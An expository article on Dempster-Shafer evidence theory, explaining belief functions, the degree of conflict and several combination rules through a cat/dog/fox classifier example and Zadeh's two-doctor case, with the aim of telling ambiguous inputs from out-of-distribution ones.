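# Dempster-Shafer evidence theory: telling conflicting evidence from unfamiliar inputs

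## How belief functions keep conflict and ignorance apart

Dempster–Shafer theory, also known as evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for representing uncertain evidence and combining it from several sources. Arthur Dempster worked out its core in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer made it into a general theory of belief in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). It extends ordinary probability by letting a person put weight on a set of possible answers without dividing that weight among its members. Researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, to merging sensor readings and, from the mid-1990s, to machine-learned classifiers.

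A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose one trained on cats, dogs and foxes returns nearly even probabilities for a new photograph. The photograph may show an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle. This input is ambiguous because the training data covered its kind, but there is good evidence for both "cat" and "dog". Or the photograph may show a lawnmower, which is unlike anything in the training data. An input unlike the training data, because its class is new or because the source has changed (a new camera, say), is called out-of-distribution (OOD). For this classifier, a wolf would be a "near" OOD input and the lawnmower a "far" one.

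The user needs to know whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, because the remedies differ. If a photograph could show a cat or a dog, a second photograph may settle the question, and "cat or dog" may be a good enough answer. If it shows a lawnmower, "cat", "dog" and "cat or dog" are all wrong. *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) shows both situations on a single plot of two classes of points. Aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variability in whatever produces the data, is high where the classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, is high far from all the data.

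Researchers commonly measure how well a score picks out the inputs that need flagging by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random case that should be flagged above a random case that should not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three OOD photographs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one OOD and one ordinary photograph, the OOD photograph scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

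### Why one probability distribution is not enough

A probability distribution over cat, dog and fox must assign them probabilities that add up to 1. Someone with strong, evenly opposed evidence will give each animal the same probability. So will someone with no evidence who follows the usual advice, Laplace's principle of indifference, and gives equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to rank.

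Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe encountered the problem while working on medical expert systems. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, they describe a patient with jaundice and four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstone and pancreatic cancer. With no evidence about the cause, a physician following the indifference principle gives each a probability of 0.25. The physician therefore assigns 0.5 to the cause being hepatitis or cirrhosis before running any tests. Gordon and Shortliffe object that the equal numbers imply more information than the physician has and erase the difference between lack of knowledge and "equal certainty".

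Denœux shows that the equal shares also depend on how finely the answers are listed. If the list is "cat" and "not cat", indifference gives cat a probability of 1/2. Splitting "not cat" into "dog" and "fox" lowers that to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the animal.

Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, argued in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000) that no probability distribution can represent total ignorance. In his example, exactly one of three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, carries a true statement, and the reader knows nothing about what is written on them. By symmetry, the reader has the same degree of belief, α, in each sheet. Smets adds that the reader has no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, so belief in "A or B" is also α. If these beliefs were probabilities, the probability of "A or B" would be 2α, because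 probabilities of exclusive events add. Then α = 2α, so α = 0, which contradicts the requirement that the three probabilities sum to 1. Belief functions need only satisfy Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B), which holds when α = 0.

A Bayesian will reject the middle step, since "A or B" covers two of the three sheets and looks like the better bet. Who is right depends on whether the number of sheets is real information. If it only reflects how someone divided up the possibilities, Smets has the stronger argument. This is often true of a classifier's list of classes, because its designer chose it.

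Smets makes a related point with a murder case. A witness whose reliability is 0.7 testifies that the killer is a man, and beforehand a man and a woman seemed equally likely. The probability that the killer is a man is then 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets argues that the testimony justifies only 0.7 of this. The other 0.15 comes from the even starting odds, which would count only if the killer were drawn at random from a population that was half male. Similarly, the class frequencies in a classifier's training data are useful information when inputs are drawn at random from the population behind that data, but they describe the wrong population when an input comes from somewhere else.

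These objections apply to a single probability distribution over the classes, which is what an ordinary classifier returns. Probability theory can also separate conflict from ignorance if a statistician keeps a second distribution over the class probabilities themselves, which is wide where data are scarce. Networks trained to output evidence do a version of this.

### Dempster's bounds and Shafer's degrees of belief

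Dempster-Shafer theory began as an attempt to generalise R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" method, which aimed to derive probabilities for an unknown parameter from observations without assuming any prior probabilities. Most statisticians found Fisher's method unsatisfactory. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started from a space with known probabilities in which each point corresponds to a set of possible answers instead of a single one. These probabilities give only upper and lower bounds on the probability of a set of answers A. The lower probability is the total probability of the points whose sets lie entirely inside A, and the upper probability is the total probability of the points whose sets overlap A. The paper also gave a rule for combining sources of information.

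Shafer took Dempster's course on statistical inference at Harvard in the spring of 1971. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that the rules of probability seemed convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief. Shafer's dissertation therefore applied Dempster's calculus to belief based on any kind of evidence, statistical or not, and renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief". Shafer meant the 1976 book that followed to explain a conjecture about weights of evidence, but few readers noticed the conjecture. To Shafer's surprise, the book succeeded because readers took up its introductory chapters, including the treatment of ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question.

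The combined name "Dempster-Shafer" came later. In a *Foreword* to a collection of papers on the theory, Shafer credits J. A. Barnett with coining it in 1981, while Smets traces it to Gordon and Shortliffe in 1984. Barnett has the better claim because Gordon and Shortliffe cite Barnett's 1981 article.

*Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016) illustrates degrees of belief based on evidence with a report from Shafer's friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9. She says that a limb has fallen on his car. This is true if she is reliable, but it may also be true if she is not. Her report therefore justifies a 0.9 degree of belief that a limb fell and a zero degree of belief that none did. The zero means only that Betty has given no reason to think the car is untouched, whereas a probability of zero would mean certainty that a limb fell. The remaining 0.1 is committed to neither possibility.

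Some critics wanted to read such numbers as cautious betting rates, or as lower limits on an unknown true probability. Shafer regards that as a different theory, and Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, regrets that the words "lower" and "upper" encouraged it, since "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". Dempster prefers to give every assertion three numbers that sum to 1: evidence for it, evidence against it, and "don't know". For the fallen limb they are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. An ordinary probability is the special case in which the third number is always zero.

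Belief functions and Bayesian analysis can give the same answer when there is plenty of evidence on one side. Shafer used both to decide whether the section of a Kansas farmhouse with the concrete floor or the one with the oak floor was built first. There were five clues, such as stubs in the attic and a neighbour's recollection, and Shafer reports that both methods gave 0.98 for the concrete section. The Bayesian analysis, however, also needed prior probabilities for seven possible histories of the house. For want of anything better, Shafer used one of the clues as the prior evidence. The two methods' answers differ when evidence is thin or divided, as it is for the classifier.

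### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

The **frame** of discernment, written Θ, is the finite list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is correct. For the photographs, Θ = {cat, dog, fox}. A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, so this one has eight, or seven without the empty set. An answer missing from the frame can never receive support, so the choice of frame matters. For example, the lawnmower has no correct answer in {cat, dog, fox}. Some designers add a catch-all class, as Denœux does with "anything else" in an example about a self-driving vehicle. Smets considered allowing weight on the empty set instead, as a sign that the truth may lie outside the frame.

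A **mass function** m assigns each subset of the frame a number between 0 and 1. The numbers sum to 1, and the empty set normally gets 0. The mass m(A) is the support for A as a whole, not for any smaller set inside it. In Denœux's example, a sensor reports that the object ahead is a pedestrian or a vehicle, and sensors of this kind malfunction 10% of the time. This gives m({pedestrian, vehicle}) = 0.9 and m(Θ) = 0.1. Assigning 0.45 each to pedestrian and vehicle would be a stronger claim, because it would support each one separately, which the sensor's report does not.

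Mass on the whole frame Θ represents **ignorance**, because no evidence has moved it to a narrower set. When all the mass is there, m(Θ) = 1, the mass function is **vacuous** and represents knowing nothing. For example, before the jaundiced patient has any tests, the set of all four causes has mass 1. At the opposite extreme, a mass function with all its mass on single answers is an ordinary probability distribution.

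**Belief** in a set A adds up all the mass that implies A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B contained in A.

**Plausibility** adds up all the mass that does not contradict A:

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one answer with A.

The plausibility of A is also 1 minus the belief in its negation. In the sensor example, belief in "pedestrian" is 0 because no mass is assigned to that answer alone, and its plausibility is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 because all the mass is compatible with it. "Pedestrian or vehicle" has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1, and "anything else" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1.

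The gap between belief and plausibility is the weight that the evidence commits neither to A nor against it, which Dempster calls "don't know". The vacuous mass function has the widest possible gap, from 0 to 1, for every set except the empty set and the whole frame. For a probability distribution, the gap is always zero. Converting masses to beliefs loses no information, because the masses can be recovered by subtraction. For instance, the mass on {cat, dog} is the belief in "cat or dog" minus the belief in "cat" and the belief in "dog".

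Under these definitions, three people can be undecided between cat and dog in different ways. The first puts mass 0.5 on each, perhaps because half of all such photographs turn out to be cats. The second has seen only that the animal wears a collar, and puts mass 1 on {cat, dog}. The third knows nothing and puts mass 1 on Θ. If asked for a single probability distribution, the first two would give identical numbers, because the second would apply indifference and split the mass equally between cat and dog.

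### The two cases and their conflict

The running example uses the frame {cat, dog, fox} and two sources of evidence about one photograph. The sources might be two classifiers or two groups of features inside a single network. They strongly support different animals in the conflict case, and both provide almost no evidence for any animal in the ignorance case.

| Case | Source | m({cat}) | m({dog}) | m(Θ) |
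|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Conflict | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Ignorance | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Even for a single source, belief and plausibility differ considerably between the conflict and ignorance cases. In the conflict case, source 1 gives "cat" a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, and gives "dog" and "fox" each a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1. In the ignorance case, each source gives "cat" and "dog" a belief of 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.95, and gives "fox" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.9.

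One can convert the masses to ordinary probabilities by sharing the mass on Θ equally among the animals and averaging the two sources. If the frame contains only cat and dog, the conflict and ignorance cases both give 0.5 for each animal. Adding fox gives about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03 for conflict, and 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for ignorance, so a single distribution can sometimes preserve the distinction. But three sources that each put 0.9 on a different animal conflict severely, and their average of a third for each animal is hard to tell from the ignorance case.

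The **degree of conflict**, κ (kappa), measures the disagreement between two mass functions directly. Take every pair of sets with one set from each source, multiply their masses, and add up the products for the pairs that have no answer in common:

κ = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with B ∩ C = ∅.

Denœux gives an example with overlapping sets. One source assigns mass 0.5 to {b}, 0.2 to {a, b} and 0.3 to {a, c}. The other assigns 0.1 to {a}, 0.4 to {a, b} and 0.5 to {c}. Three pairs are incompatible: {b} with {a}, {b} with {c}, and {a, b} with {c}. The products of their masses are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.1, which sum to κ = 0.4.

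In the conflict case of the running example, the only incompatible pair is {cat} from source 1 and {dog} from source 2, because Θ overlaps with everything, so κ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the ignorance case, two pairs are incompatible, cat with dog and dog with cat, so κ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Shafer's witness example shows what the 0.81 means. Suppose a second friend, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9, independently of Betty, and says that no limb fell. Before anyone hears their reports, the probability that both women are reliable is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the reports contradict each other, the women cannot both be reliable, and κ is the probability that was assigned to that now impossible case. Rules for combining sources differ mainly in what they do with this 0.81.

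A large κ need not be a fault. Dempster calls conflict "neither uniformly good nor bad" and notes that ordinary Bayesian inference, written in these terms, typically has conflict close to 1 because data rule out most of what was possible beforehand. A small κ is just as easy to misread. Two sources that both put 0.9 on cat and 0.1 on Θ have κ = 0, lower than the 0.005 of the ignorance case, yet they give a firm answer. The two cases differ in the mass each source puts on Θ, which is 0.1 when the sources support cat and 0.9 when they have almost no information.

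## Combining evidence from several sources

A combination rule merges two mass functions over the same frame into one. Most rules begin with the same calculation and differ in how they handle the conflict κ, which is 0.81 in the conflict case. Some keep it visible in the output, while others turn it into support for the animals or into ignorance.

### Multiplying masses and intersecting sets

Suppose one source supports "cat or dog" because the animal wears a collar, and another supports "cat or fox" because its ears are pointed. If both are right, the animal is a cat. The shared calculation applies this reasoning to every pair of sets, one from each source, and gives the product of their masses to the answers the two sets have in common:

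m∩(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with B ∩ C = A.

If each source puts 0.8 on its two animals and 0.2 on Θ, then "cat" receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although neither source put any mass on "cat" alone. "Cat or dog" and "cat or fox" receive 0.16 each, and Θ receives 0.04.

Researchers call this step the conjunctive combination. In the conflict case, multiplying cat by dog puts 0.81 on the empty set, cat by Θ puts 0.09 on cat, Θ by dog puts 0.09 on dog, and Θ by Θ puts 0.01 on Θ. In the ignorance case, cat gets 0.05 × 0.05 from the pairing of cat with cat and 0.05 × 0.9 from each of the two pairings of cat with Θ, for a total of 0.0925. Dog gets the same, Θ gets 0.81, and the empty set gets 0.005.

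The mass left on Θ is always m₁(Θ) × m₂(Θ). A vacuous source therefore changes nothing, and any other source lowers the ignorance.

Many rules are ways of sharing out κ, the mass on the empty set. They fit a single formula, m(A) = m∩(A) + s(A) × κ, where the shares s(A) add up to 1. Smarandache and Dezert, in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, trace the formula to Inagaki and, about ten years later, to Lefèvre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe. They also note that it allows infinitely many rules, so a rule needs further justification.

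### Where the conflict goes

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

m(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − κ) for every non-empty set A.

The example of the two friends who contradict each other about the fallen limb shows why we divide. They cannot both be reliable, so either only Betty is (0.09), only Sally is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). These probabilities sum to 0.19, so the probability that only Betty is reliable rises to 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.474. The same arithmetic in the conflict case gives cat 0.474, dog 0.474 and Θ 0.053.

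The user can't tell from that output whether two sources contradicted each other or one source reported evenly split evidence. A single source that reported 0.474, 0.474 and 0.053, combined with a vacuous one, would give the same result with κ = 0. The low mass on Θ still distinguishes the output from the ignorance case, where the mass on Θ is 0.814.

If both sources put all their mass on single answers, Dempster's rule multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales, as Bayes' rule does with a prior and a likelihood. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) give a new proof that the rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. Critics object to the rescaling. In the most famous objection, Lotfi Zadeh's example, two doctors disagree almost completely, and combining their opinions gives certainty in a diagnosis both thought very unlikely.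 Daniel replies in *Several Notes on Belief Combination* that the rule is correct, however large the conflict, whenever the sources are independent and reliable and their mass functions express what they really meant, but that real applications often don't meet those conditions.

Smets's rule stops after the conjunctive combination and leaves κ on the empty set, so the conflict case gives cat 0.09, dog 0.09, Θ 0.01 and the empty set 0.81. Smets did not rescale because that makes sense only if the true answer is in the frame, which he did not want to assume. Smets (1990) gave axioms to justify how the theory combines two distinct pieces of evidence. He called the result Dempster's rule, but Pichon and Denœux point out in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2010) that arguments of this kind single out the version without rescaling. They add an argument based on the principle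 that nobody should hold more belief than the evidence justifies. Among rules of a certain family that leave a mass function unchanged when it is combined with a vacuous source, Smets's rule gives the least committed result.

Smets's rule keeps conflict and ignorance separate, as the classifier's user needs, but the mass on the empty set can mean two things. Suppose the photograph shows a wolf, and one source supports dog while the other supports fox. The empty set receives a large mass, which correctly indicates "none of the listed animals". The empty set receives just as much mass when an ambiguous photograph of a cat leads one source to support cat and the other to support dog.

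Ron Yager's rule moves κ to the whole frame. All the other masses stay as the conjunctive combination left them, and

m(Θ) = m₁(Θ) × m₂(Θ) + κ.

Yager reasoned that sources in conflict cannot give a reliable result, so the conflicting mass should count as ignorance. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, call this "epistemologically honest" because it does not inflate the remaining evidence. However, Yager's rule is a poor choice for separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because two sources with strong, opposed evidence produce nearly the same mass function as two with almost none. Θ gets 0.82 in the conflict case and 0.815 in the ignorance case, and cat and dog get about 0.09 each in both. A system that uses Yager's rule has to store κ separately to tell the two cases apart.

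Inagaki connected Dempster's and Yager's rules with a parameter k. Every set other than Θ receives (1 + kκ) times its conjunctive mass, and Θ takes the remainder. Setting k = 0 gives Yager's rule and k = 1/(1 − κ) gives Dempster's. Larger values of k assign still more of the conflicting mass to the more specific sets. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing k.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed treating each clash separately. If the two sets overlap, both sources are presumably right and the answer is in the intersection. If they do not, one source is presumably wrong, but the answer is still in one set or the other:

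m(A) = m∩(A) + the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A.

In the conflict case, this puts 0.81 on {cat, dog}, so belief in "cat or dog" is 0.99 while belief in either animal alone is only 0.09. That describes an ambiguous photograph well. In the ignorance case, it puts 0.81 on Θ and only 0.005 on {cat, dog}.

This separation works only if the conflicting claims leave out at least one possible answer. If the frame contains only cat and dog, {cat, dog} is Θ, and Dubois and Prade's rule becomes Yager's. Conflict can also go to Θ on the three-animal frame, if three sources each put 0.9 on a different animal. The product of the three masses, 0.729, then goes to {cat, dog, fox}, which is the whole frame, so it counts as ignorance.

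The fifth proportional conflict redistribution rule, PCR5, described in Smarandache and Dezert's *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, returns each piece of conflict to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses the sources gave them. If source 1 puts mass a on one set and source 2 puts mass b on a set that conflicts with it, the conflict is ab. The first set gets back a × ab/(a + b) and the second gets b × ab/(a + b).

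In one of Smarandache and Dezert's examples, source 1 gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to Θ, and source 2 gives 0.3 to B and 0.7 to Θ. The conflict is 0.18, and PCR5 returns 0.12 of it to A and 0.06 to B. The result is A 0.54, B 0.18 and Θ 0.28. Dempster's rule would give Θ 0.34, because it rescales every mass, including the one on Θ. Smarandache and Dezert object that Θ overlaps with everything, so it is never part of a conflict and should receive no share of it. In the conflict case of the running example, PCR5 gives cat 0.495, dog 0.495 and Θ 0.01, which hides the disagreement at least as much as Dempster's rule does.

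With three or more sources, PCR5 can give more of the conflicting mass to a set backed by one source than to a set that two sources each back more strongly. Suppose one source gives A 0.2 while two others give B 0.3 and 0.4. The product of these masses is 0.024, and PCR5 divides it in the ratio of 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.009. Martin and Osswald's variant, PCR6, adds B's masses instead of multiplying them. The ratio becomes 0.2 to 0.7, so A gets 0.005 and B gets 0.019. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), the two variants differ only when at least two sources in a conflicting product support the same set.

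### Averaging and the disjunctive rule

Two other rules skip the intersection step, so they never produce any κ. Averaging takes the mean of the masses the sources give each set, weighted if some sources deserve more trust. For ordinary probability distributions, it gives the usual average of the probabilities, which Sentz and Ferson count in its favour. In the running example, it leaves the mass on Θ at 0.1 in the conflict case and 0.9 in the ignorance case, as in the individual sources.

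Averaging does not increase support when sources agree. If two sources each give cat 0.9, the average is still 0.9, even if their evidence is entirely separate. Averaging also lets a vacuous source change the result, unlike the conjunctive combination. Averaging "cat 0.9" with a vacuous source halves the support for cat to 0.45 and raises Θ to 0.55. Smarandache and Dezert regard this as a serious defect, since a source with no information should have no effect.

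The disjunctive rule, also from Dubois and Prade, suits a user who knows that at least one source is reliable but not which one. It replaces the intersection with the union:

m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with B ∪ C = A.

If one source supports cat and the other supports dog, the disjunctive rule assigns their combined support to "cat or dog", so no conflict arises. But the result is less specific. Two sources that each put 0.9 on cat yield only 0.81 for cat, and combining any source with a vacuous one puts all the mass on Θ, because the vacuous source might be the only reliable one.

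The table gives the results for both cases. Cat and dog always receive equal masses, so they share a column.

| Rule | Case | {cat} and {dog}, each | {cat, dog} | Θ | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Conflict | 0.474 | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Dempster | Ignorance | 0.093 | 0 | 0.814 | 0 |
| Smets | Conflict | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Smets | Ignorance | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| Yager | Conflict | 0.09 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
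| Yager | Ignorance | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.815 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | Conflict | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | Ignorance | 0.0925 | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0 |
| PCR5 | Conflict | 0.495 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| PCR5 | Ignorance | 0.095 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Averaging | Conflict | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Averaging | Ignorance | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | Conflict | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | Ignorance | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0 |

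Yager's is the only rule in the table that makes the two cases look alike. Of the others, only Smets's also reports κ.

### Discounting an unreliable source

Instead of changing the rule, a user can weaken a doubtful source before combining it. Shafer's discounting operation multiplies the source's masses by its reliability r, a number between 0 and 1, and moves the remainder to the whole frame:

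m′(A) = r × m(A) for every A other than Θ, and m′(Θ) = r × m(Θ) + 1 − r.

A reliability of 1 leaves the source unchanged, and a reliability of 0 makes it vacuous. For example, Betty says without qualification that a limb fell, and discounting her report by her reliability of 0.9 gives the 0.9 and 0.1 used earlier.

Discounting can settle a conflict if the user knows which source to doubt. If source 2 in the conflict case has a reliability of 0.5, its mass on dog falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and Dempster's rule gives cat 0.83, dog 0.08 and Θ 0.09.

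Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, describes two ways to estimate the sources' reliabilities. If labelled examples are available, the user can estimate a classifier's reliability from its record of which classes it mistakes for which. Otherwise, the user can measure how far each source is from the others and trust outliers less. In the simplest version of this second method, a source's reliability is 1 minus its average distance to the other sources, where a distance of 0 means two sources are identical and 1 means they are certain of different answers.

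The distance method works badly for the conflict case. Martin's preferred distance, Jousselme's, is 0.9 between the two sources, so each gets a reliability of 0.1. Their masses shrink from 0.9 to 0.09, and Dempster's rule returns cat 0.083, dog 0.083 and Θ 0.835, which is almost the same as the ignorance case. The method discounts both sources because, with only two, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

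A source that disagrees with the majority may be the correct one. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) gives the example of several sensors that cannot see a target behind an obstacle, while one in a different position sees it perfectly. Discounting that sensor because it disagrees would discard the only useful observation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying masses is valid only when the sources are distinct, meaning that no piece of evidence counts more than once. Dempster admitted that this condition is hard to pin down in practice. In Daniel's examples, two military experts who watch an aircraft from the same hotel terrace have highly dependent beliefs, especially if they had the same training. One expert on the terrace and another at a radar station several kilometres away can count as independent. Likewise, a doctor who takes the same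 X-ray twice has only one piece of evidence, while an X-ray and a laboratory test provide two.

Sources with identical mass functions are not necessarily dependent. Daniel imagines three people judging the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910, one from a forecast, one from a postcard and one from a photograph in a journal. If all three sources point to sunshine, their mass functions may be identical although the evidence is separate. Whether two sources are distinct depends on where their evidence came from. By that standard, two classifiers trained on the same photographs are closer to dependent sources than to distinct ones.

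Dempster's rule assumes that sources are independent, so counting the same source twice can raise belief without adding evidence. For example, a source puts 0.9 on cat and 0.1 on Θ. If a user mistakes a copy of it for a second source, the rule leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on Θ and raises cat to 0.99. Counting the source a third time raises cat to 0.999.

The same result follows from adding weights of evidence. If a source gives mass 1 − exp(−w) to a set and the rest to Θ, its weight of evidence for that set is w. A mass of 0.9 corresponds to w = 2.30. Under Dempster's rule, weights for the same set add, so two copies of the source give 4.61, which corresponds to a mass of 0.99.

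Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, proposed the cautious rule for sources that may overlap. For each set, it takes the larger of the two weights instead of their sum. Combining two copies of "cat 0.9" therefore gives a weight of 2.30 and a mass of 0.9, the same as one copy. Denœux writes the rule in terms of exp(−w), so the larger weight appears there as the smaller number. The rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged.

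The cautious rule first splits each mass function into separate weights for separate sets. Smets had shown that there is exactly one way to do this whenever some mass remains on Θ. When all the mass is on single answers and Θ, the weight for an answer is ln(1 + m(A)/m(Θ)), which in the ignorance case is 0.054 for cat and the same for dog. The cautious rule keeps the weights at 0.054 and returns the original masses, with 0.9 on Θ. In the conflict case, the sources have weights for different animals, so the result is the same as with Smets's rule, with 0.81 on the empty set.

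More complicated mass functions can have negative weights. Denœux gives an example on the frame {a, b, c} with mass 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on Θ. If the first two masses came from separate sources, combining them would also have put some mass on b alone. There is none, so b gets a weight of −0.56 to cancel it, which Smets interpreted as a "debt of belief". The cautious rule always takes the larger weight, so combining this mass function with a vacuous one replaces −0.56 with 0 and changes the result. Pichon and Denœux count the cautious rule's lack of a neutral element among its main differences from Smets's rule.

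Dependence between sources can also make ignorance look like conflict. Combining fifty copies of the source from the ignorance case (0.05 on cat, 0.05 on dog and 0.9 on Θ) by multiplying masses leaves only 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005 on Θ and raises κ to 0.85, more than in the conflict case. Dempster's rule returns cat 0.483, dog 0.483 and Θ 0.035, very close to its output for two strongly opposed sources. This would be a fair result for fifty separate observations, because many weak clues pointing equally to cat and dog are evidence of an ambiguous animal. But if the same weak clue was counted fifty times, the result makes an unfamiliar photograph look ambiguous.

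Lefèvre and Elouedi argued that this growth of κ makes Smets's empty-set mass a poor sign of conflict once there are many sources. Mass on the empty set can never leave it, so the total tends towards 1 even without real disagreement. Their own rule moves between Dempster's and Smets's according to the distance between the sources. At distance 0, when the sources are identical, it removes all the conflict as Dempster's rule does, and at distance 1, when they are certain of different answers, it keeps all of it as Smets's does. In the conflict case the distance is 0.9, so the rule keeps most of the 0.81.

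Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* gives another way to check whether a conflict is real. Multiplying the masses pairs up two sources' claims as if the sources were independent. Cattaneo considers every pairing consistent with what each source reported, and suggests choosing one with the least conflict when independence is in doubt. The smallest possible conflict is the largest amount, over all sets, by which one source's belief exceeds the other's plausibility. In the conflict case, source 1 gives cat a belief of 0.9 and source 2 gives it a plausibility of 0.1, so the conflict is at least 0.8 however the sources depend on each other, compared with 0.81 if they are independent. In the ignorance case the minimum is 0, so the conflict of 0.005 comes entirely from treating the sources as independent.

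### Adding sources one at a time

A rule is associative if the grouping of the sources does not affect the result. Dempster's, Smets's, the disjunctive and the cautious rules are associative. The others are not, and grouping can change their results a lot. Suppose three sources assign 0.9 to cat, 0.9 to dog and 0.9 to cat, with the rest on Θ. Yager's rule gives cat 0.828 if the first two sources are combined first, but 0.099 if the two cat sources are combined first. Dempster's rule gives cat 0.908 in any order.

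Yager's solution was to store the conjunctive combination, with κ still on the empty set, and combine each new source with that. The user moves κ to Θ only when they need an answer, so the order of the sources doesn't affect the result. In the example, this always gives cat 0.099. Averaging needs only a running total and a count. Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 need more than the total κ, because their results also depend on which sets conflicted.

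Smarandache and Dezert consider associativity convenient but not essential, because one can always process all the sources together. This is reasonable for a fixed group of classifiers, but less so for a camera that keeps supplying new frames.

The choice of rule also depends on what the user can assume about the sources and the frame:

| Rule | Reliability of the sources | Distinct evidence? | Complete frame? | Associative? |
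|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | All reliable | Required | Required | Yes |
| Smets | All reliable | Required | Not required | Yes |
| Yager | Doubtful when they conflict | Required | Required | Only with κ stored |
| Dubois and Prade | All reliable if they overlap, one if they clash | Required | Required | No |
| PCR5 | Equally reliable | Required | Required | No |
| Averaging | Equal, or set by weights | Not required | Required | Only with a running total |
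| Disjunctive | At least one reliable | Required | Required | Yes |
| Cautious | All reliable | Not required | Not required | Yes |

Martin also treats these assumptions as a guide to what caused a conflict. If a source is unreliable, discounting reduces its influence. If the frame lacks the true answer, Smets's rule allows for that possibility, and if the sources share evidence, the cautious rule or averaging avoids counting it twice. A large κ alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

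## What goes wrong when sources conflict strongly

The choice of combination rule matters little while the sources mostly agree, but a great deal when the conflict between them, κ, is close to 1. Most of the argument about such cases goes back to one example with two doctors.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh set out the example in a 1979 memo and repeated it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. A patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to tumour.

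The only pair of claims that agree is tumour with tumour, and their product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other three pairs conflict, so κ = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001, so tumour gets a mass of 1. The rule therefore makes a tumour certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given tumour one chance in a million.

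Other methods give very different answers:

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | empty set 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Θ 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | {meningitis, concussion} 0.9801, each other pair 0.0099 |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |
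| Dempster after 10% discounting of both doctors | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | Θ 0.053 |

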